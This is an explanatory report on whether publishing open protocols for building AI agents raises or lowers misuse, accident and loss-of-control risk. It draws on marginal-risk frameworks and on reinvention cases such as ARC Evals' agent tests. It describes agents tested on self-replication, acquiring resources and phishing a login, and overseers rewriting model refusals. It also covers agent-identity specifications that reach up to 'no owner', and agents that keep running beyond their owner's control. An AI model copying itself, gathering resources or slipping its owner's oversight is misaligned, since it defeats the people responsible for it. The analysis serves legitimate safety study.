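# Does publishing an open protocol for building AI agents raise or lower safety risk?

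## What an agent-building protocol contains and what a copier gets

An AI agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, together with software that lets it take repeated actions towards a goal. By itself, the model can do little more than take in text and produce text. It has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops, as the model-sharing company Hugging Face explains in a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The surrounding software lets the model open files, run commands or search the web, and feeds back the result of each action so that the model can take account of it in the next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, uses this feedback to distinguish an agent, which revises its next step, from a fixed script, which carries on whatever happens.

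Much of what people have written about how they build agents is free to read. An agent-building protocol ("protocol" for short) is a published document, with or without code, that a reader can use to learn how to assemble and run an agent. The method is what a reader can learn from the protocol. It does not include the model the agent runs on or the experience of running it.

Once a protocol is published, anyone can copy it and the publisher can't recall it, so people disagree about whether publishing makes harm more or less likely. Some fear that a good protocol lets people build capable agents they could not have built otherwise. Others reply that the protocol is easy to reinvent and that studying it openly makes agents safer. Both claims depend on what the protocol contains.

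A working agent needs a model, a scaffold, agent files and operational experience. The scaffold is the software around the model that prompts it, carries out its actions and returns the results. Agent files are text files that give one agent its instructions, character, memory and skills. Operational experience is what builders and agents learn from running agents, such as which prompts fail, which permissions are safe and how to recover from errors.

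Many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, treats the two words as near-synonyms, and so does Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but concedes that usage has not settled. In this report, "scaffold" refers to both.

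### The loop

Every agent runs on the same basic cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the equivalent for Claude Code, with a harmless worked example.

A user types a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test is a short program that checks whether other code works correctly.) The scaffold combines that request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and any earlier conversation, and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model replies with a request to run the tests. This reply is only text, so nothing happens on the user's computer until the scaffold reads it and runs the command. The scaffold then sends the output, which shows three failures, back to the model. The model asks to read the faulty file and its tests, and the scaffold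 returns their contents. In its third reply, the model proposes an edit and another run of the tests. The scaffold does both, and all three tests pass. The model then replies in ordinary prose with no tool request, which signals the scaffold to stop.

The scaffold carries out the actions the model proposes, so any check on those actions beforehand has to be in the scaffold or in the computer system underneath it. Anthropic's software lets a developer approve some tools in advance, block others, and cap the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have stopped the agent in the example before it made the edit. The software sets neither cap by default, and people who write their own scaffold choose their own limits, or none.

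The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's apparent memory is text that the scaffold stores. The scaffold resends the conversation with each call, and the prompt grows with every step. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set length.

None of this takes much code, so the part of an agent that makes it act is easy to copy. *How to Build an Agent* (Ball, 2025) walks the reader through a working file-editing agent of under 400 lines, most of them boilerplate. Barbaste and colleagues found a smaller one, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of roughly 100 lines. Its developers report scores on a standard set of software-repair problems in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so they can't be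 used to rank the systems, but they do show that a capable agent can be very small. The extra code in larger systems is mostly for safety, error recovery, cost control and ways of adding features. Mini-SWE-Agent's only safety provisions are limits on cost and on the number of steps.

An agent that is easy to build is not necessarily good. *Build an autonomous agent using this simple recipe*, a letter to readers of DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, shows how to build an agent that is "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable" with a few lines of code.

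### What present-day protocols look like

Ball's tutorial is a protocol written as code. Others are mainly prose, and the best known is OpenClaw, an open-source program that spread very fast in early 2026. It runs on its owner's machine and connects a model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

A folder of plain text files defines an OpenClaw agent's character. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md the agent's name, and USER.md the owner's preferences. MEMORY.md holds long-term memories, and there is a separate log for each day. Another folder holds skills, which are written know-how for particular jobs. The scaffold inserts the main files into the prompt when a session begins. OpenClaw's default instructions tell the model: "You are a fresh instance each session; continuity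 lives in these files."

The same default instructions include rules of conduct, such as not running destructive commands unless the user explicitly asks for one. These rules are instructions to the model and do not technically prevent it from taking an action. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the folder is "not a hard sandbox", so the agent's tools can reach files elsewhere on the machine unless the owner turns on a separate isolation setting.

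Smaller projects have tried to turn these habits into general specifications. *Agent Continuity Protocol* (HelixYoda, 2026), a draft dated 3 February 2026, describes a directory much like OpenClaw's and a six-step routine for starting a session, in which the agent checks the state record, reads the identity file, the instructions, the long-term memory and the recent journal, then confirms continuity. It also includes advice on what to delete from memory and a set of increasingly strong identity checks, from a bare claim to a cryptographic chain linking sessions. HelixYoda is an AI system that collaborates with a consultant named Suhit Anantula, whose earlier work the draft adapts. A similar specification, etchgit, keeps an agent's values, decisions and reflections in git, the system programmers use to track changes to files. It defines five levels of ownership, from the lowest, where the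 owner fully controls the agent's identity, to the highest, where there is no owner, which it describes as a theoretical limit.

Neither specification contains a model, so the reader has to find one to supply the agent's intelligence. One of etchgit's design principles is that an agent is not its model and that the agent's identity should outlast any change of model. HelixYoda's sample state record lists the model in one line of text, next to the name of the platform. OpenClaw's configuration likewise identifies a model by provider and name, and the owner can swap one for another.

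### What the copier still lacks

The files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another come to about 50 kilobytes, roughly the length of a long magazine article. This is consistent with the default settings, which allow at most 60,000 characters of these files into the prompt, apart from a small separate allowance for the owner's profile. A large model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it can do, are about twenty million times larger. They take up about one terabyte for a model of 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Over a slow home connection that uploads ten megabits a second, the agent files would take a fraction of a second to upload and the weights more than nine days. An agent could therefore copy its own files far more easily than a model could copy its weights.

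The agent files are small because nearly everything that makes them work is outside them, so it is easy to read too much into the comparison.

A copier first needs a model, which they must either rent from a provider or download and run themselves. Ball's tutorial, which stresses how little is involved in building an agent, still requires a key to Anthropic's paid service. The copier must also pay for computing time for as long as the agent runs. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each round requires another call to the model with a longer prompt.

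OpenClaw stores model logins, credentials for messaging services, configuration and session records outside the agent's folder, and its documentation advises against putting passwords or keys in the folder even when the owner's backup is private. An exact copy of the folder would therefore not include access to the owner's mail or chat. The folder does contain the agent's memory, so OpenClaw recommends keeping the folder private too. The project publishes the empty template, and a copier would get a filled-in set of agent files only if their owner published or lost them.

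Experience is harder to classify, because agents write some of it down as method. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University runs several of these agents, and *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a newly deployed one as generic. A week later, the agent has an email account, a browser and a collection of notes. When the lab's agents needed email, they installed and configured the software, then wrote down the procedure so that they could repeat it after a restart. This is the lab's own upbeat account, and it includes no measurements. Anyone with an agent's files can copy what it has written down. The rest of its experience stays in accounts, in the set-up of a particular machine, and in what the people who run it know.

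### Communication standards and open weights

Agent-building protocols differ from communication standards, which are also called protocols. The best-known communication standard in this field is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which sets a common format for connecting tools to scaffolds so that a tool can work with many vendors' products. In Bolin's example, a user adds a weather service to Codex through MCP, and "get the forecast" joins the list of tools that the model can request. A programmer can learn from the MCP specification how to connect the weather service, but not what instructions to give the agent, how to ration its memory or when to stop it. MCP also has safety problems, but they concern connections. For example, Codex's isolation of shell commands does not extend to tools that arrive through MCP, which have to enforce their own limits.

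Skill files are much closer to a protocol, because they pass written know-how from one agent to another. They are also slightly more common. Barbaste and colleagues found support for the standard skill format in nine of their eleven systems and for MCP in eight.

Open weights differ from a protocol in a more important way, because publishing them gives away the ability itself. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and no provider can refuse service. A protocol describes how to use an ability that the reader has to get elsewhere. Someone with both a protocol and a downloaded model needs only hardware and electricity to run an agent. The risk from a protocol can therefore change after publication as models change, and the same text can be harmless with one year's models and less so with the next year's.

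### The harms, and the exact question

The relevant harms are deliberate misuse, accidents, and agents that nobody controls. In deliberate misuse, someone builds an agent to defraud people or break into their computers. Accidents happen when careless users give an agent their passwords and full access to their computers, and it deletes or discloses something it shouldn't. An uncontrolled agent keeps running after its owner has lost track of it, or spreads to machines where it never had an owner.

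A published method affects these harms in different ways. A skilled criminal may learn nothing from a tutorial that leaves a curious beginner with a badly secured agent. Releasing a 90-line loop like the one Barbaste and colleagues print at the end of their study is also very different from releasing detailed notes on keeping an agent running and solvent without supervision, though both count as "method". Whether publishing an agent-building protocol raises or lowers risk can therefore depend on who uses it, which part of the method is published, and what the alternative to publishing is.

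## How to weigh the effect of publishing a method

The marginal risk of publishing a protocol is the difference between the harm that occurs with the protocol public and the harm that would have occurred otherwise. The comparison is needed because a fraudster who builds an agent from a published protocol might have built much the same agent without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use the term for the misuse risk that open-weight models add to what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk, which is the total, because catastrophes are too rare to give good evidence about the total.

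How much risk a protocol adds depends heavily on the baseline, which is what would happen if it weren't published. That baseline could be a world with no public guides to building agents, the guides that are public today, or the guides that other people will have published by next year. The same document might add a lot of risk compared with the first and almost none compared with the last. AI companies face a similar choice when they assess new models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of their safety policies, found them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

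Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for making the comparison. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the release adds risk, considers how defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

They also worked through two cases. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged that the models added considerable risk of faked sexual images of real people, because unskilled users could now target a particular person and good defences were hard to find. These judgements date from February 2024, and the first assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.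 Even so, the two cases show that one release can add little to one kind of harm and a lot to another, and the same could be true of a protocol.

### Whom does published knowledge help?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the most detailed account of when publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people trying to stop them. The paper is about AI research in general, so applying the factors it identifies to agent-building protocols takes some interpretation.

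Shevlane and Dafoe begin with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. An attacker might work it out alone, learn it from other attackers, or read it in somebody else's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the last possibility. They argue that if everyone expects someone else to publish soon, everyone will publish, so each researcher should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a community setting a norm, but it is less convincing for a lone publisher whose restraint nobody would copy, because attackers could still learn the method from the other publication.

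To use a published method, attackers must also come across it, understand it and have whatever else the job requires. A beginner's protocol is easy to understand, but the reader still needs a model, accounts and some experience running agents. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. For example, someone who learns which actions a scaffold blocks can look for ones it allows.

Together, these two factors imply that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". For a protocol, it probably excludes both criminal groups with their own engineers and people who can't install a program. Who falls in the zone depends on what the publisher releases. Ready-made code extends it to less skilled people, while a new insight matters most to experts who had nearly reached it themselves.

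It also matters how many people could misuse a method but would not discover it themselves. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that publishers can share easily discovered information widely if the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated actors, who probably have it already. Sharing the same information can be risky if there are many unsophisticated misusers, because many of them would never have worked it out.

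Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders would have known about the problem without publication. A warning is useful only to people who were unaware of the problem, and large technology companies employ researchers who may well have found it first. Publication helps more if it brings in additional people to work on a solution.

A solution also has to exist, which is less likely when a weakness is fundamental to the system than when it is superficial. Defenders may be able to detect an attack but not stop it. Any solution then has to spread, which is easy if one company can change its website and hard if millions of people must change their habits. An unsafe default setting in a scaffold is relatively easy to fix because the maintainers can change it in the next version, although people running old copies still have to update. Fraud by agents that imitate people is much harder to stop.

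Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of disclosure. A researcher can release a general result without the code, put extra work into defensive tools and publish those, or share some material only with other researchers.

### Why software security may be a poor guide

People who find a flaw in software commonly warn the maker, wait for a fix and then publish. OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from this practice when it held back the full version of its GPT-2 text generator in 2019. Its critics also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the work, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that holding it back was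 futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often improves security. Programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and deliver it through automatic updates, and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own anyway. Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in every affected building. Publication favors attackers even more with nuclear weapons, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

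They expect many misuses of AI to resemble the locks more than the software, because AI can take the place of a person in ordinary social life. In 2019, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection of fake voices might help, but it could require surveillance of calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team filtered out the generated articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on them.

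Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They argue from examples and don't measure how much harm any publication caused or prevented.

Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse, and it applies only partly to agents. When an agent deletes its owner's files, the fault may lie in the scaffold or its settings, which somebody can fix. In an appendix on unintended harm, they write that if a technology is dangerous because of a defect, researchers can delay publication until they have repaired it. A protocol's author can likewise delay publication to fix an unsafe default. But when a criminal uses a protocol that works as intended, there is no defect to repair.

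### Ideas, details and careless readers

Writers on biological security use a broader category, the information hazard. Lewis and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define it as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a forum post on biological risks, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish classify these hazards by whether the information is an idea or the details of carrying it out, and by whether the person who receives it is malicious or careless.

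All four combinations can arise with agents. A criminal might get the idea of running a fraud with an unattended agent, or might already have the idea and need the prompts that make it work. A careless person might hear that other people let agents manage their email and try it without preparation, or might copy a working set-up and leave out the security settings. Crawford and colleagues imagine a case of the last kind, in which a laboratory assistant repeats an experiment she heard about at a conference but misses a few inconspicuous sentences in the original paper about the need for a genetic kill switch, and the altered bacteria escape. A reader of OpenClaw's documentation could make the same mistake by copying the folder of agent files and overlooking the warning that the folder does not confine the agent.

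Withholding the details may not be enough. Crawford and colleagues report that a lack of technical detail has held back weapons programmes, particularly terrorist ones. A summary of the literature on information hazards by Nonlinear, a charity incubator, includes the opposing argument that the general idea can create most of the danger. Its example is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible but spread only after publicity. The basic idea of an agent is already public, so most new protocols add only details. But a protocol that described a new harmful use would spread a new idea, even if it left out the details.

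Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and argue that the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous one to publish. That piece may be tacit knowledge, skill that people have but have not written down. The hazard can also grow after publication. Scientists put the smallpox genome online before anyone could readily build a virus from its sequence, and cheap DNA synthesis later made the same information more dangerous. Better models can likewise make a published agent protocol more dangerous.

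Secrecy can cause harm too. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. Withholding it limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually examined the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claim about antitoxins.

### A worked example

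The following calculation shows how these considerations combine. All of its numbers are invented, so none is an estimate of real harm.

Suppose someone publishes a clear protocol with sensible safety settings. It reaches 1,000 people who want to misuse agents and 100,000 people who already build them for ordinary purposes. It also attracts 50,000 people who would not otherwise have built an agent.

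| Group (all figures invented) | Without the protocol | With the protocol | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 would-be misusers, $1m per success | 1.0% succeed (10 people) | 1.2% succeed (12 people) | +$2.00m |
| 100,000 existing builders, $5,000 per accident | 2% have an accident (2,000) | 1.5% have an accident (1,500) | -$2.50m |
| 50,000 new builders, $5,000 per accident | None build agents (0) | 1.5% have an accident (750) | +$3.75m |
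| Net change | | | +$3.25m |

With these invented numbers, publication does harm even though it makes each existing builder safer. The accident rate falls by a quarter, but accidents rise from 2,000 to 2,250 because more people are building agents. Williams and colleagues say more generally that the risk of accidents from AI models is likely to grow with the number of users.

Percentages alone would mislead here. The misusers' success rate rises by a fifth while the existing builders' accident rate falls by a quarter, which looks like a good trade only if one ignores the number of cases and the harm they cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms. Heart attacks kill so many more people than sharks do that the same 5% rise would cost far more lives.

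The result depends on what the 50,000 newcomers would have done without the protocol. If they would all have built agents anyway, from a worse guide that leaves 2% of them with an accident, the protocol prevents 250 accidents in this group and reduces harm by $1.25m instead of adding $3.75m. The net change for all three groups becomes -$1.75m, so publication reduces harm even though the protocol and its readers' accident rate are the same as before.

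It may also be that only some of the newcomers would have used the worse guide. With the other invented numbers fixed, publication reduces harm if more than 65% of them, or 32,500 people, would have used it, and adds harm if fewer would have.

A similar adjustment applies to the misusers. If they would have found an equally good guide elsewhere, the extra $2m disappears. Williams and colleagues set out the conditions for a similar argument about rival AI models. Applied to guides, those conditions are that misusers know about the other guide, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. But the other guide would also have made the existing builders safer, so a publisher who claims credit for the $2.5m saving can't also assume that only misusers would have found the other guide.

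The sum leaves out the benefits of using agents. In the first version, an average benefit of more than $65 for each newcomer would outweigh the $3.25m of added harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework also omits the benefits of release, as well as the downsides of withholding. A simple total also treats harm to a builder who voluntarily risked an agent deleting files the same as harm to a fraud victim who chose no such risk.

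The calculation also omits rare catastrophes, which could easily outweigh everything else. In the second version, an additional one-in-500 chance of a $1bn disaster (both numbers also invented) would add $2m of expected harm and reverse the result. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework can't account for risks that nobody has thought of, and adding entries to a table wouldn't solve that.

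Finally, publication and some of the harm it causes can't be undone, whereas someone who waits can still publish later. A publisher who expects to learn more soon therefore has a reason to wait, even when the expected benefits slightly outweigh the harms. Nonlinear's summary includes a further correction for the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic of several people to decide for everyone.

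### Objections to such sums

Anyone can get the answer they want by inventing the inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more disciplined approach, in which analysts first use historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review to estimate how each step of a harmful scenario would go without language models, and then estimate how much the models add. This approach suits fraud and hacking, which have a long record, much better than loss of control over AI, which has no earlier version to serve as a baseline.

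Rough calculations can still show which facts matter. In the example, a researcher would learn more by finding out whether closer to 30% or 90% of newcomers would have built agents anyway than by refining the estimate of harm from an accident. When uncertainty remains large, Lewis and colleagues favour caution because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it, though the botulinum case shows that caution has drawbacks too.

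A more fundamental objection is that people can use marginal risk to excuse contributing to a harm because others contribute too. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes an imaginary laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. A second laboratory that was just as careless would not make the first any less to blame. Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel in which a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could claim that its failure to protect him made no difference, yet courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

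A commenter on the blog post challenged its arithmetic with a deliberately simple model. In it, each AI developer has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted that the original calculation was too simple. But the correction sharpens the moral problem, because the third developer can truthfully claim to have added little to a terrible risk.

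Marginal risk measures what one decision changes, which is a separate matter from blame and collective policy. If twenty people publish nearly identical protocols, withdrawing one changes almost nothing, while an agreement among all twenty might change a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field is the right one when such an agreement is possible. When it isn't, a publisher who follows their advice may give up the benefits of publishing without preventing any harm.

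Small increases in risk can also add up unnoticed if each publisher compares a new protocol only with the latest ones, since each step can look harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could hide a rise in absolute risk across the industry. Williams and colleagues found that at least six AI companies' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

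The remedy is to also measure the total effect since a fixed date. For agent-building protocols, this would mean estimating how all the guides published since, say, 2023 have together changed safety risk. That total is not enough to decide whether to publish the next guide, since withholding it would not undo the effect of the earlier ones, but it can show that a series of individually defensible decisions has together increased risk.

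## Whether the method would be reinvented anyway

People who see little danger in publishing agent-building protocols often argue that an agent's ability comes mostly from its model, not from the method used to build it. They also argue that competent people can quickly reinvent the method, so withholding it delays them very little and publishing it adds little risk.

There is good evidence that a programmer can rebuild a simple agent quickly. It is less certain that publishing a protocol therefore adds little risk, because most people are not programmers, and many who could build an agent don't until somebody shows them one they want.

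### Rebuilding an agent from a redacted report

The best-documented case began in August 2023, when ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023). The group tested four agents, three running on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, to see how close they were to being able to earn money, buy computing power, copy themselves to new machines and change course when a plan failed. Each agent had one run at each of 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files, and one of the hardest was to trick a real student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university login. A human overseer simulated the results of actions that might affect other people and rewrote the model's refusals, but generally gave no other help.

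Only nine of the agents' 48 runs succeeded, and these covered just four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent produced a usable Bitcoin wallet or counted the dogs in a photograph. Several agents got stuck repeating a command that had already failed.

Kinniment and colleagues used only techniques that were already public and did not claim much technical novelty for their design. They still kept their code private. They also left the full transcripts and the detailed notes on each agent's strengths and weaknesses out of the first version of the report, because they were wary of helping people build dangerous agents. A later version prints the prompts and links to the transcripts.

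Soon after the first version came out, Thomas Broadley's *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* (2023) described an agent he had written by himself. Like the simplest of ARC's agents, it had GPT-4 run commands in a loop, but it could also operate a web browser. He used one prompt for every task, changing only the task description, and spent perhaps two to three hours improving it. He tried nine of the 12 tasks. His agent completed all four that ARC's agents had completed, and it also set up the Bitcoin wallet. It partly completed the dog task, calling an image-recognition service but misreading the answer as one dog instead of three. It failed to find a company's new employees, install an open model on a rented server or write another agent. Broadley skipped the other three tasks because he thought the agent would almost certainly fail.

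Broadley had therefore matched ARC's results without the material that ARC held back. This is real evidence that such an agent is easy to rebuild, but its scope is limited. Broadley had read the report, so he already knew the general design and the tasks, and knew that the design could do some of them. He improved his prompt while working on the same tasks he was reporting, and tried some of them more than once, so his slightly better score doesn't mean he had built a better agent. The two to three hours cover only the prompt, not the code.

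More importantly, the agents he matched failed at nearly everything difficult. A programmer who can quickly match agents like these might need far longer to match a good one.

### Several people with the same idea

Other builders did not need ARC's work. Harrison Chase released LangChain, a free package of code for connecting language models to tools and data, in October 2022, before ARC's work was public. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (Chase, 2025), he recalls it as a side project of about 800 lines. He had met people at meetups who were experimenting with language models, and he turned the common patterns in what they built into code.

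Chase didn't work in isolation, though. LangChain's account of its beginnings also mentions research papers from the same period, such as ReAct and Self-Ask with Search, which demonstrated what a model could do as part of a larger system. LangChain shows that people would have built agent software without ARC, but not that they would have done so if everybody had kept their methods private.

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) gives an older example while arguing more broadly for openness. Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which often improves the answer. Christiano reports that people came up with it independently several times within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He adds that several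 people independently came up with tools like LangChain and Auto-GPT. Christiano was well placed to know, but he doesn't name the inventors and had encouraged ARC Evals to share more, so his account is more a participant's recollection than a documented history.

Auto-GPT is the most awkward case for both sides. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer, posted it online on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. It used GPT-4 to plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, and many developers soon made their own versions. Richards told ARC Evals in writing that he had been inspired by a description of its tests in the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's document on the model's risks. A description of a safety test, published without any code, thus helped bring about one of the best-known early agents. In the terms that Crawford and colleagues use for biological hazards, the system card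 had spread an idea, and withholding the details couldn't have prevented that.

ARC Evals thought a project like Auto-GPT would probably have emerged soon anyway, and BabyAGI is good evidence for this. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle investor who didn't consider himself primarily a software developer, posted this similar program within days of Auto-GPT. Fortune (2023) reports that he got the idea from a different source, after noticing people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondering whether GPT-4 could run a whole company. His original program didn't carry out the steps it proposed, but other developers soon added that ability. If OpenAI had cut the description of ARC's tests from the system card, Auto-GPT itself might not have been built, but something like it would probably have appeared within weeks.

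All of these examples share a bias that makes reinvention look more reliable than it is. Somebody eventually notices when two people invent the same thing, but outsiders can't count the methods that one company kept secret and nobody else reinvented.

### How much time withholding buys

A method can be discovered early and still spread slowly. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that made the technique famous came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. If Christiano is right about the early rediscoveries, a few people knew a useful method for more than a year before it became widely known. A clear public guide in 2020 might have shortened that period. It might also have been ignored, since Christiano attributes the slow spread to limited access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well.

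The time one skilled person needs to rebuild a method is a poor measure of how long withholding it delays others. The delay also depends on how many people are looking for the method, whether their models are good enough to make the search worthwhile, and how much others have already published.

On all three counts, withholding a basic scaffold delays others much less now than it did in 2020 or 2023. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) goes through the public source code of four scaffolds (Pi, OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw) to explain how they work. It begins with a small agent that Grootendorst and a co-author wrote for teaching. Withholding another general-purpose scaffold would therefore delay almost nobody.

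Models can now also write the scaffold themselves. One of ARC's 12 tasks in 2023 was to write a language-model agent, and all four of its agents failed. One wrote a program that used the same stop marker as its own scaffold, so the scaffold cut off the agent's output partway through. Broadley's agent produced a script too crude for the job. Still, Broadley thought in 2023 that a non-programmer with help from ChatGPT could reproduce his code. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can now write a program as long as Ball's 400-line tutorial from a plain request, run it and correct the errors, so someone who wants a basic scaffold only needs to be able to describe it.

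Publishers often compromise by describing a method but withholding the code. This compromise is now weaker, because a reader can give the description to a coding agent and ask for the code. It is also harder to claim that methods will be reinvented regardless of what anyone publishes, because models learn from public text and code, including many tutorials and scaffolds. Past publishing is probably part of why rebuilding is easy today. The ease of rebuilding in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that restraint across the whole field would have achieved nothing in 2022.

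More demanding methods may take longer to reinvent. Chase writes that building reliable agents "is quite hard". His company sells tools for that purpose, which gives him a reason to think so, but LangChain's history supports him. By the summer of 2023, developers were complaining that the package gave them too little control. The company released a second framework, LangGraph, in early 2024, then rebuilt LangChain on top of it for a new version in October 2025. If a small team worked out how to keep an agent dependable for weeks without supervision, others might need months or years to catch up, and withholding the method would delay them by that long.

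### When a programmer can rebuild it but most people can't

Even if a programmer could rebuild a method in a weekend, publishing it could still make a difference, because it would reach people who can't program, people who wouldn't spend the weekend on it, and people who had never thought of it.

Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw alone as a "weekend project" and released it in November 2025, according to *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026). Binns argues that software acting on its own was not new, but that one system handling so many separate jobs was. Artem Sorokin, an AI engineer, told TechCrunch, in remarks that AIChief repeated, that OpenClaw was "nothing novel" as research, but that combining existing parts had carried it over a new threshold of capability.

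By mid-February, less than three months after its first code went online, OpenClaw had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to bookmark projects they like (Willison, 2026). FitzGerald (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* that it then prompted nearly every major Chinese technology company, including Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, to launch an equivalent. Nvidia built its own version directly on OpenClaw's framework.

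These companies had plenty of engineers who could have combined the same parts earlier, but they apparently lacked a popular example. This is a serious problem for the reinvention argument, which relies on the step from "competent people could build it" to "competent people would have built it". With OpenClaw, many of them did so only after someone had published a version that people wanted.

Packaging also matters to people who could never have built an agent. Fortune attributes BabyAGI's popularity partly to its simpler code and whimsical name. All four of ARC's agents failed at the task of finding two recent hires and their email addresses. A reader of ARC's report tried the same task with a commercial browsing agent they had never used before. Without building anything, the reader came close to completing it in about 20 minutes, though one or both of the hires had joined slightly too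 long ago to count.

Good packaging is slow work, so how quickly someone can rebuild the underlying loop is a poor guide to how quickly they can package it well. Steinberger himself advised non-experts to avoid OpenClaw, according to SpaceDaily, and Binns notes that installing it securely takes some time and technical knowledge, although Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, called it "very easy" to use. In February 2026 the company AI.com advertised a secure version for people with no technical skills, but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name. OpenClaw's developers were still simplifying the installation ten months after the first release, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

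Making a method easier to use widens Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", the range of people who are skilled enough to use a published method but not to invent it themselves. A publisher who makes an old method easy to use may therefore add more risk than one who describes a new method in terms that only engineers can follow.

### Whether easy reinvention favours publishing

Broadley hesitated to release his agent's code because he thought better scaffolds sped up dangerous progress in AI about as much as they helped safety research. But others could easily reproduce the code, so he wondered whether releasing it would matter. A commenter replied that ease of reproduction couldn't settle whether to publish, because making an agent twice as easy to reproduce halves both the benefits and the harms of publishing it, so whichever was larger stays larger.

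This is correct if reinvention shrinks both by the same proportion. Let *B* be the harm that publication would prevent if nobody could get the method in any other way, and *H* the harm that it would cause. Let *b* be the share of the benefit that would arrive anyway through reinvention, and *h* the share of the harm. The net benefit of publishing is then

(1 − *b*) × *B* − (1 − *h*) × *H*.

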